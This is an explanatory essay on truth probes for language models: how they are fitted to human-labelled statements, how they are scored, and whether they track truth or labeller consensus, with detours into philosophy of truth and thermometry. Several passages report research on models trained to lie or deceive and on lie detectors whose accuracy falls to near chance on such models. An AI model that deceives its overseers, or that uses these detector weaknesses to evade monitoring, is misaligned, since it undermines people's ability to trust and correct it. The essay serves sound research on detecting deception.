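# Truth probes and the human judgment behind their labels

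## What a truth probe is and where labels enter

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Researchers train it on statements already labeled "true" or "false" and test it on other statements labeled the same way. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to predict what a picture showed from the internal computations of an image classifier, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to true and false sentences in 2023.

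People want truth probes because a model's output is an unreliable guide to what the model has encoded. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors the raters cannot spot. If the model internally represents these claims as false, a probe might reveal that. Much of the recent work is therefore called lie detection.

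The labels come from people, or from procedures that people designed. A probe that agrees with the labels may therefore be tracking either the truth or the labellers' consensus about what is true.

### Activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists using the surrounding text. For example, the numbers for "bat" may start out representing features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). An activation is the list of numbers for a given token after a given layer.

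A model produces many activations that a probe could read. The main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. Most researchers take the activation at the last token, because each token's activation in this kind of model depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole sentence. The choice of layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues could separate simple true and false claims about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but arithmetic claims became separable only in much later layers.

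A full stop at the end of a statement affects what a probe measures. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." With the full stop, both sentences end in the same token, so any difference in the activations there must come from what the model computed about the earlier words. Without it, a probe could separate true from false statements slightly better than chance even before the first layer, because its input was the word "star" or "planet" itself.

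### Fitting a linear probe

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe measures how far each point lies along one direction in that space by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. If activations for true statements lie towards one end and those for false statements towards the other, researchers call that direction a truth direction.

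Logistic regression is the most common way to find the weights. It finds the w that brings σ(w · (h − μ)) as close as possible to the labels, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The mass-mean probe needs no search. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, define its direction as

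θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the statements labelled true and μ⁻ the mean activation of those labelled false. An example with invented activations of only two numbers shows the whole procedure.

| Statement | Activation | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (5, 4) | true | 7 |
| Mâcon is in France | (3, 2) | true | 3 |
| Dharān is in Ecuador | (2, 5) | false | −3 |
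| Chicago is in Canada | (0, 3) | false | −7 |

The two statements labelled true have the mean (4, 3) and the two labelled false have the mean (1, 4), so θ = (3, −1). The probe scores a statement by subtracting the overall mean, (2.5, 3.5), from its activation and taking the dot product of the result with θ. The Paris statement scores 3 × 2.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 7. Positive scores count as true. A new statement, "Toronto is in Canada", with the activation (4, 1), would score 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 7, so the probe would class it as true.

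The two methods can find different directions. Marks and Tegmark explain that if the model also encodes another feature along a line that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression will tilt its direction to reduce the interference, whereas the mass-mean direction need not. In their larger models, the two methods classified statements about equally well. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four types of probe and reports the highest accuracy for logistic regression and another linear method. A small neural network did worse, so the simplicity of linear probes does not seem to reduce their accuracy much.

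### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of statements for which the probe's classification matches the label. It depends on where one sets the cut-off between true and false. The other common measure, AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), doesn't require a cut-off. Vicidomini explains it as the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting as half. In the example above, every statement labelled true scores higher than every statement labelled false, so the AUC is 1. Random scores would give about 0.5.

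Unlike an AUC near 0.5, an AUC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but has them the wrong way round. Poulis and colleagues got AUCs close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 when they trained probes on plain claims about cities and tested them on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares a similar case from Marks and Tegmark's accuracy figures with a baseline classifier that sees only the wording. A mass-mean probe trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" had an accuracy of 0.07 on "x is smaller than y" in a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 in one with 70 billion. The wording-only classifier scored 0.00 on the same test. Probes trained on plain and negated claims about cities transferred far better. They scored 0.96 and 0.99 on negated Spanish translations, where the wording-only classifier scored 0.50, so they were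 clearly using more than the wording.

A probe with a high AUC can still miss many positives when few false positives are allowed. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a truth direction with AUCs from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 models, but at a cut-off allowing 1% false positives, the median share of positives it caught was only half. The gap is wider in *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests a probe for falsification by AI agents. That probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. For monitoring a model in use, the share of cases caught at a low false-positive rate is probably the number to look at.

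### Truth, label and representation

A statement's truth depends on the world, its label is an entry in a dataset, and the model's representation of it is part of the model's internals. Nothing guarantees that these three agree.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The sentence is false, and a person can label it so by checking a map. But Bissau may not have appeared in the model's training data, in which case the model may represent the sentence as neither true nor false. A probe with only two possible outputs must still classify it as true or false.

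Labels can also be factually wrong. A Victorian physician who thought that bad air spread cholera would have labelled "Bad air spreads cholera" as true. That label would not show whether a language model trained on both Victorian and modern texts represents the claim as true, as false, or as something Victorians believed.

Published descriptions of truth probes often fail to distinguish a statement's label, its truth and the model's belief about it. Poulis and colleagues explicitly treat truth as agreement with the "gold label", the label their dataset takes to be correct (usually called ground truth). Keller and Eisenmann, describing the same kind of experiment for newcomers, call the labels "the truth of the statements". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes fitting a probe to labelled statements and then using it to tell whether the model "believes" a new one. Inferring belief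 from a probe fitted to labels needs a separate argument.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, quote a definition on which an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false". Labeling an output as a lie therefore requires knowing what the model represents as true, which can't be looked up in a reference book. They ask the model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, take a consistent answer as its default belief, and discard any question where that answer disagrees with the ground truth. This suits their purpose, but it leaves only questions where the model's default answer already matches the label.

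Work at the UK's AI Security Institute shows how much can go wrong with such labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to represent the sky as green, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning stated a belief that their answers contradicted. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had reached a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie. On the 13 trained models, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The researchers acknowledge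 that their approach is somewhat circular, because showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection.

### The three places where labels enter

**Fitting.** Labels determine which activations go into which average, and therefore the probe's direction. If the labeller gets the two obscure cities of the four wrong, marking Mâcon false and Dharān true, the means become (3.5, 4.5) and (1.5, 2.5), and the direction changes from (3, −1) to (2, 2). The scores are now 6 for Paris, 2 for Dharān, −2 for Mâcon and −6 for Chicago, so the new probe matches all four labels, including the two wrong ones. It also gives the Toronto statement a score of −2 and classes it as false.

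A line through activation space has two ends, and the geometry alone does not determine which one means "true". In the example, (3, −1) and (−3, 1) lie on the same line, but swapping one for the other reverses every verdict and turns an AUC of 1 into 0. Logistic regression and mass-mean probes use the same labels to fit the line and to choose which end means "true". Methods fitted without labels need another way to choose.

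Vicidomini's method shows how little is missing. It takes the difference d between the activations of the two sentences in each pair and finds the line along which these differences are largest. Swapping the labels within a pair turns d into −d, but the calculation uses only the product of d with itself, ddᵀ, in which the minus signs cancel. Somebody could scramble every label within the pairs and the line would stay where it was. One bit of information remains, namely which end is true, and Vicidomini takes it from labels. (Writing the pairs also took someone who knew that the Sun is a star, so human knowledge was present before the fitting began.)

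Burns and colleagues also fit their probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that puts a statement and its negation on opposite sides. To decide which side means "true", they use labels to compute the accuracy both ways and report the higher one. This gives a small advantage, raising the average score for random guessing from 50% to roughly 52% on a test set of 400 questions, about the size they mostly used. They also describe a way to choose the side without labels in principle. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the side it falls on is the false side. This works only if the model handles "and" correctly, and they didn't use it in their evaluations.

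**Scoring.** Accuracy and AUC both measure agreement with labels, however the probe was built. The probe fitted to the mistaken city labels is 100% accurate against those labels. The same four verdicts have an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.75 when scored against a map. Someone with only the mistaken labels would see only the perfect score.

### What "truth versus consensus" asks

Consensus here means what most members of a named group accept. The group has to be named because different groups, such as physicians in 1850 and physicians today, hold different opinions. A truth-tracking probe's outputs follow whether the statement is true, while a labeller-tracking probe's outputs follow the label the labelling procedure would assign, even when that label is wrong. Both probes give the same output on "Paris is in France" because the statement is true and the procedure would label it true.

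Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and they write that they do not try to distinguish true statements from those that are widely believed or that educated people believe. They did separate truth from likely text by using negated sentences. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", their largest model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 across their negated claims about cities and −0.89 across the negated Spanish translations, so a probe that only tracked probability would have done badly on both. Separating truth from a group's consensus in the same way would require statements that the group gets wrong, labeled by a procedure that does not make the same mistake.

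## The argument that every label carries a human judgment

People would also have to choose that other procedure, so its labels might only record a second group's opinion. Suppose a survey finds that most of the public believes "Humans use only a tenth of their brains", while a neuroscience textbook lists the statement as false. A researcher might record the survey result as "consensus" and the textbook's answer as "truth", then report that a probe's outputs match the truth. But the researcher has only shown that the outputs match neuroscientists' consensus rather than the public's.

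The general argument has four steps.

1. Researchers fit and score probes against labels, not against facts.
2. Every label is the output of a labelling procedure, such as a person's answer, a vote, a reference work, a program or a later event.
3. People carry out each of these procedures, design it or decide to accept its results.
4. Therefore an experiment that sets "truth" against "consensus" compares the outputs of two procedures, and both depend on people.

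The first two steps just describe how the experiments work. The third is hard to deny because it is so broad. It covers someone answering from memory, a programmer writing a calculator and an astronomer trusting a telescope. The dispute is over what "depend on people" means in the conclusion.

On a weak reading, the claim that every label carries a human judgment means that people had some part in producing every label. On a middle reading, the labels also contain those people's mistakes. On a strong reading, "true" means no more than "accepted by some group", so a label can be right or wrong only about what that group accepts. It would then be pointless to look for a probe that tracks truth rather than opinion. On the middle reading, such a probe could exist but would be hard to recognise.

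### People have a part in every label

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, defend at least the weak reading for all of machine learning. They argue that people construct every ground truth by deciding which sources to trust, how to interpret observations, which values to record and who checks them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. They examine four ways of producing reference data and find such decisions in each.

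Even direct measurement, which seems to depend least on people, involves human judgment. Researchers who catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the site without the crater and a later one with it. They would have labeled a recent crater with no earlier image "not fresh", however sharp its edges. In another Mars project, a model that sorted the surface into 14 terrain types was only 74% accurate. The investigators then merged the types into five and trained a new model, which was 92% accurate. Högberg and colleagues point out that neither set of labels is right until somebody says what the classifier is for. A team choosing a landing site for a rover might need all 14 types.

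When experts supply the labels, their interpretation becomes the reference. In one project, neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices, and developers treated these regions as the true values. For crowdsourced labels, the reference is agreement among the workers. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped label ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by confirming whether a picture contained a given thing. The dataset includes only the pictures on which enough of them agreed.

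The last source is synthetic data, where people control almost everything, but more human involvement does not have to mean more error. For instance, researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test how well radiologists and software detect them. Because the researchers placed the nodules themselves, the labels recording their locations are about as reliable as labels can be, even if the nodules don't look enough like real ones.

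Högberg and colleagues answer four opposing views. To the view that datasets are simply the best available record of natural facts, they reply that different choices in making a dataset would have led to a different record. To the view that an expert is always right, or that an expert or a crowd is a neutral sensor, they reply with evidence that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier assessments of the same case. Crowds vary as well. They accept that more data, or more kinds of data, might improve a model's performance, but deny that it would remove the need for choices. They also argue that documenting all these choices, which some consider too much work, is necessary if people are to use the data in the right contexts.

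These replies are enough to establish the weak reading. They establish less about truth and consensus, because many of the choices determine which question the labels answer rather than whether the answers are correct. Asking which of 14 terrain types a patch of ground belongs to is different from asking which of five, and both questions can have a correct answer. Similarly, somebody had to decide that a dataset for truth probes would cover cities and countries. That decision limits what the probe's score can show, but it doesn't affect whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true.

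### People's mistakes can end up in the labels

One of Högberg and colleagues' examples does affect whether the answers are correct. A widely used dataset describes mushrooms by their physical features and labels each one "edible" or "poisonous". The labels come from an Audubon Society field guide, which also had a category for mushrooms of unknown edibility. The dataset's creator put those mushrooms in the poisonous class and did not record which ones they were.

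Treating mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous is sensible advice for foragers, but the label is factually wrong for any that are actually edible, and the dataset gives no way to find those entries. If someone turned the dataset into statements of the form "This mushroom is poisonous" and tested probes on them, a probe that followed the facts would score lower on those mushrooms than one that followed the field guide's caution.

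Other kinds of labelling procedure go wrong too. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) considered how institutions could hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. They say such institutions would need a "ground truth process" to decide whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. They accept that any mechanism would make errors, and that evaluators can be wrong even about supposedly settled questions. They mainly define a settled question as one that is uncontroversial among the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly. This is probably as good a working rule as anyone has, but it still relies on consensus among a particular group of people. If a dataset takes its labels from such questions, the labels don't separate what is true from what nearly everyone who has looked into it accepts.

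To deal with this, Evans and colleagues suggest marking many judgments as provisional and re-evaluating them continuously. They would also let an AI system disagree with the consensus if it does so with enough caution, for example by saying that the Earth seems flat to it but that almost every scientist disagrees. Truth datasets usually have no equivalent, since a label is "true" or "false" and stays that way until somebody corrects it.

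Using language models to write labels is a newer source of mistakes. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking labels proposed by a model. Checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of rejecting it. A dataset might therefore be described as fully verified by humans even though it still contains the model's mistakes. This is a problem for truth probes because the model that proposed the labels and the model under study may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text.

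Munir and colleagues also object to treating disagreement between annotators as noise, and want datasets to preserve it. Many of their cases are questions such as whether a comment is hateful or how safe a street feels, which men and women, or members of different communities, may answer differently without anyone being wrong. The objection is weaker for statements about capital cities. If one annotator in ten says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, those annotators are mistaken, though their answers still tell us something about the annotators.

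The middle reading is right about many labels, but it doesn't follow from the weak one. When a person designs or carries out a labeling procedure, their mistakes pass into the label only if their contribution is of a kind that lets them through. A programmer who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 can write a correct multiplication program, and it will return 56. The program may have a bug, but there is no particular reason for the bug to reproduce her belief about 7 × 8. Similarly, a clerk who was sure that the losing candidate would win can still record the election result accurately.

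Step 3 therefore groups together procedures that deserve different amounts of trust. If someone labels a statement from memory, the label is that person's opinion. If they look it up, the label is the opinion of whoever wrote the reference work, plus any copying errors. If they use a program or a proof checker, opinion enters mostly through the choice of what to compute and how to translate it. For each procedure, we would want to know which mistakes it makes and whether the group whose consensus is in question makes the same ones.

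### Whether "true" could just mean "accepted"

People have a part in every label, but that doesn't determine what the labels are about. People also draw every map and decide which streams are too small to include, yet a map can still be wrong about where a river runs. Concluding that "true" means "accepted by some group" also requires a theory of truth on which being accepted is all there is to being true.

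The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) distinguishes defining truth from finding a criterion of truth, a feature people can use to judge whether a statement is probably true. Philosophers have often confused the two projects. A labelling procedure is a criterion. Every criterion that people use depends on people, more or less by definition, and this is compatible with any account of what truth is.

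On a realist account, a statement is true if things are as it describes, whether or not anybody can find out. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam came to defend a view of this kind in the 1990s. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, quotes Putnam's example, "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe". (In 1893, a Massachusetts jury acquitted Borden of murdering her father and stepmother.) Putnam holds that the sentence may be true even if nobody can ever establish it, and that it would be true simply because she killed them. If a dataset labeled the sentence false because of the verdict, the label could be wrong even if every historian agreed with it.

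Epistemic theories of truth look more promising for the strong reading, because they define truth by what people would believe, or be justified in believing, under suitable conditions. The best-known early version is in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, where the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce (1878) wrote that by truth we mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Peirce illustrates this with separate measurements of the speed of light, although the definition taken alone sounds like consensus. One person might use the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and a third laboratory apparatus. Their results may differ at first, but they move towards the same value as each person improves the method.

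Peirce then considers the objection that this makes reality depend on what people think. He answers that reality is independent of what any finite number of people think. Stubbornness could even cause everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human species lasts, and it would still not be the opinion that enough investigation would produce. If another species with the ability and the will to investigate arose later, it would eventually reach the true opinion. By Peirce's definition, then, a belief shared by every human who ever lives can be false. The philosopher Catherine Legg describes his account as arguably more objectivist than those of later pragmatists.

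Putnam himself held an epistemic theory before he moved to realism. In 1981 he called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability", and he added that it is independent of justification here and now, though not of all justification. Wright sets out a version of this that Putnam's later remarks suggest:

P is true if and only if, were P appraised under sufficiently good conditions, P would be believed.

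The conditions that count as good depend on the statement. For "There is a chair in my study", Putnam's list includes being in the study with the lights on, having good eyesight and not being drugged or hypnotised. The person who labelled the statement may have been in another building. So under this definition, too, a label can be wrong, and this is more likely for statements that are hard to check.

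The local conditions also help with an objection by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, which Wright reconstructs. Suppose a statement is true exactly when people would believe it under a single set of ideal conditions, and let Q be the statement "Conditions are ideal". If conditions were ideal, Q would be true, so by the definition people would believe it. But if people would believe Q under ideal conditions, then by the definition again Q is true and conditions are already ideal, which is absurd. Putnam's version blocks the simplest form of this argument, because good conditions for seeing a chair need not be good for judging whether one's conditions are good. Wright doubts that this settles the matter for every statement.

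The philosopher Richard Rorty came closest to the strong reading. He once described truth as "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying", and later admitted that the phrase was provocative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that this makes truth relative to whatever one's audience will accept and confuses it with justification. Rorty also wanted to keep the ordinary use of "true" in warnings such as "what you said is justified, but it might not be true". That warning is hard to make sense of if being true is the same as being accepted. A defender might reply that a better-informed audience could reject the claim, but defining truth by what a better-informed audience would accept moves the view back towards Peirce's.

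The strong reading also undermines the use of the four-step argument to criticise truth probes. The criticism is that a probe might follow a group's opinion, including its mistakes. But if "true" means "accepted by the group", the group has made no mistakes, and a probe that follows its opinion perfectly is a perfect truth probe.

Högberg and colleagues write that "All of our 'truths' are constructed", and they prefer "constructing sense" from data to "making sense" of it because the latter suggests an independent ground truth. Yet they also ask whether merging the mushroom classes introduced errors, and they warn that ambiguous labels in dermatology could lead developers to overestimate accuracy and put patients at risk. Both concerns are reasonable, and both depend on some mushrooms being edible and some patients being ill regardless of the label.

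### Why thermometers do not settle the matter

If the strong reading fails, a defender of truth probes may reply that the rest of the argument would apply equally to every measuring instrument. People design thermometers and decide which readings to trust, yet few conclude that thermometers track only the consensus of physicists. The defender may then ask why probes should be held to a stricter standard.

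The history of thermometers makes this a serious objection, because early investigators had no true temperatures to check their instruments against. NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* compare three thermometers filled with different liquids. All three read 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point, but they disagree in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
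|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, one must plot its expansion against temperature, which already requires a correct thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. One attempted solution was to mix equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees and see which thermometer read 50. This works only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat everywhere on the scale, and checking that also requires a correct thermometer.

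Operationalists respond that each type of thermometer defines its own standard of temperature, so none of them is mistaken. This is the strong reading applied to temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, realists object that this view gives no good explanation of what scientists mean by measurement error or why they try to reduce it. They also object that it makes it hard to explain why different methods so often give similar results, which realists explain by saying that the methods respond to the same facts.

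In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This counted heavily against mercury, since an object cannot have two temperatures at once.

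Regnault's air thermometers would all have agreed on the wrong temperature if air expanded unevenly in the same way at every density, so their agreement did not prove that they were correct. A similar test for truth labels would be to check whether several annotators from the same group agree. Disagreement would be a reason to distrust the labels. If the annotators agreed, that would show that the group has a stable opinion, but the test would miss any mistake that the whole group makes.

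A dispute over furnace temperatures involved more varied methods. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured high temperatures by how much a piece of clay shrank. His critics' alternatives included timing how long a hot object took to cool, which assumed that cooling followed a simple law, and using an air thermometer, which assumed that air expanded evenly. Neither assumption had been proven. Chang, quoted in NYU lecture notes, concluded that the critics' standards were individually as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other." This agreement is better evidence than Regnault's, at least against a shared mistake, because cooling and the expansion of air are different processes, and it would be a coincidence if both methods were wrong by the same amount.

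Chang's account also gives defenders of probes some reason for optimism. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* notes discuss what he calls epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. The first standard of temperature was how hot things felt. People came to trust thermometers because the readings broadly agreed with that feeling, and now use them to explain why a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Human labels could perhaps play the same role for truth probes. Researchers would fit a probe to statements that nobody doubts, and eventually use it to correct human judgments about harder ones.

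The objection is right that dependence on people does not by itself discredit a measurement, but it omits a difference between thermometers and truth probes. Nobody testing a mercury thermometer was trying to rule out the possibility that it measured physicists' opinions, whereas a truth probe might track what some group of people thinks instead of what is true. The reference values used to test the probe often come from those same people, or from people who share their beliefs.

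Suppose someone builds a sensor and wants to know whether it responds to a room's temperature or to how warm people would say the room is. On a hot day, a humid room feels warmer than a dry one at the same temperature. If the reference values come from asking people, a sensor that also responds to humidity will match them better than a perfect thermometer, and the builder will choose the wrong instrument. A mercury thermometer with poor glass would also give wrong reference values, but its errors would be unrelated to how warm people feel, so they wouldn't systematically favor the humidity sensor.

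The labels used to test a truth probe can contain the same mistakes as the people whose opinion the model may be representing. Such a mistake is a shared error. Suppose Victorian physicians labelled a set of medical statements, and the rival hypothesis was that the probe tracks their opinion. If they labelled "Bad air spreads cholera" as true, a probe that tracked the truth would be marked wrong on that statement, and one that tracked their opinion would be marked right. Ordinary labelling errors make a test less precise, whereas shared errors bias its result towards the hypothesis that the researcher hoped to exclude.

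How much the human judgment in labels matters depends on whose opinion the probe might be tracking instead of the truth. Suppose present-day epidemiologists labelled the same statements. Their errors would do little to favour a probe that tracked the opinion of physicians in 1850, because the two groups are wrong about different things, so the labels could show that the probe does not simply repeat that older opinion. But the labels could not show that the probe tracks the truth rather than the opinion of present-day epidemiologists, which a language model trained on recent text has had ample opportunity to learn.

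Adding annotators with the same education would do little to expose any errors they share, just as buying more mercury thermometers from the same glassworks would do little to expose a common flaw. Wedgwood's critics checked his temperature measurements against several methods that had no common reason to be wrong in the same direction. For truth labels, such methods might include proof checkers and records of events that took place after the model's training.

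## Why scores against labels cannot separate truth from the labeller's opinion

Most tests of truth probes have no independent check of this kind. They compare a probe's outputs with a single set of labels. If two properties agree on every labelled statement, no score on those statements can show which one the probe tracks.

Suppose geographers accept every true statement in a dataset about cities and reject every false one. A probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks the geographers' opinion would give the same output on every statement, so they would have the same accuracy, AUC and recall at any false-positive rate. Adding a million more statements of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

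Fitting the probe has the same problem. "True" and "accepted by geographers" would be identical columns of ones and zeros, so logistic regression would find the same weights, and therefore the same probe, whichever title the researcher gave the column.

### A game with two possible readings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game in which a prompt tells a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. By design, the true bit and the prescribed answer always differ with rivals and always match with allies. Jayabahu calls the match with allies "perfect aliasing".

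A probe fitted on ally trials to predict the true bit is therefore also fitted to predict the prescribed answer. On rival trials, one set of labels is the reverse of the other, so the probe's AUCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained a model with 9 billion parameters until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Someone who thought of it as a truth probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still easy to read. (These probes also had about twice as many examples to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties.)

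The identification problem does not mean that a probe will follow the unwanted property. When another model in the same game gave rivals one fixed answer whatever the bit was, the probe fitted on ally trials still had an AUC of 0.815 for the true bit. In a further experiment, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly but had AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Perfect scores where the properties coincided were therefore almost no help in predicting how a probe would perform where they differed.

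Jayabahu could find this out because the game fixes the secret bit, so nobody's opinion about it matters. For statements about the world, a similar test needs cases where opinion is known to be wrong.

### Why usable datasets make truth and opinion coincide

Such cases are scarce in truth datasets for a good reason. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that something inside a model should meet to count as a belief. One condition is accuracy, which means that the beliefs a probe reads off should mostly be true on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. To test this, researchers need claims they know to be true or false and that the model had a fair chance to learn. That excludes "humans have free will" and "string theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity", although we would like to know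 what models represent about them.

The remaining claims are settled, and many other properties coincide with truth on settled claims. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being both true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. A probe that tracked either of these properties would pass the accuracy test.

Starting with obvious truths has been compared to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter begins by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder questions, such as monetary policy, for later. This is a sensible way to begin, but it has the same limit. An interpreter who has heard people apply a word only to obvious facts can't tell from those uses whether it means "true" or "everybody knows that".

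Herrmann and Levinstein also consider judging a model's beliefs by whether they are reasonable given its training text, rather than whether they are true. They reject this because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. Those falsehoods would be ideal for separating truth from opinion, so much of the problem is that they are hard to list.

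Marks and Tegmark accept the same limit. They set aside the difference between truth and what educated people believe, and add that they cannot separate truth from "verifiable" either. They wanted statements their models were very likely to understand, so that a probe's failure would not simply reflect the model's ignorance. When they adapted an existing collection of claims labelled by people, they left out those on which the labellers disagreed. This probably removed many bad labels, but it also removed the statements most likely to show a difference between truth and opinion.

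Researchers can deal with a rival property once they have thought of it. Azaria and Mitchell's original dataset contained no sentences with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark suggest that in such cases a probe might be detecting how closely the words in a sentence are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, which goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". Training a probe on both kinds of sentence makes the association useless for predicting the labels, and Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better when trained this way.

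Negation can't separate truth from opinion. Anyone who accepts "Beijing is in China" will reject "Beijing is not in China", so adding "not" reverses both the truth of the statement and people's opinion of it. Translating a statement or joining it to another with "and" usually doesn't separate them either. This is also why Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence across related sentences is insufficient, and also require that the model use the representation.

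*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog essay, illustrates how adding training examples rules out alternatives to telling the truth one at a time. Suppose we train a model to reject superstitions with questions about broken mirrors and cracks in the pavement, where the right answer is always "Nothing; anyone who says otherwise is just superstitious". The model may learn to give this answer to every question, including what happens if you stick a fork in an electrical socket. Adding the socket question with its correct answer rules that out, but the examples still fit the rule "give the top-voted answer on Quora".

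The test sets that von Klinski and colleagues built for lie detectors also rule out alternative explanations one at a time. In one, the true statements are the unlikely ones. In another, the truth conflicts with what a character played by the model believes, and in a third, it conflicts with the instructions. A probe that passes all three is not simply tracking likelihood, the character's beliefs or the instructions, but it could still be tracking the opinion of the people who decided which statements were true.

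### What wrong labels do to the scores

A probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks the labeller's opinion get the same score if every label is correct, but the one that tracks opinion scores higher if some labels are wrong.

If 30 of 1,000 statements have the wrong label, a perfect truth-tracking probe disagrees with the labels on those 30 and scores 97%. A probe that tracks the labeller's opinion repeats all 30 mistakes and scores 100%. A researcher who chooses the probe with the higher accuracy will choose the one that tracks opinion, and will assume that the other made 30 mistakes.

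The gap between the scores of a probe that tracks truth and one that tracks the labeller's opinion is larger on contested items, where two labelling procedures give different labels. Suppose experts and the public disagree about 100 statements, and the experts are right about 85 of them. A probe that tracks truth perfectly agrees with the experts on those 85 and with the public on the other 15, while a probe that tracks expert opinion perfectly agrees with the experts on all 100.

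This test can still rule out a probe that tracks the public's opinion, because such a probe would agree with the experts on none of the 100 statements. But a probe that agrees with the experts on 85 may be tracking the truth perfectly, or it may be tracking the experts' opinion and making random errors on the other 15. We could tell these apart only if we knew which 15 statements the experts got wrong.

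The damage depends on whether the labels and the probe tend to be wrong about the same statements. Let a be the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly, and e the share of labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the probe's expected agreement with the labels is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

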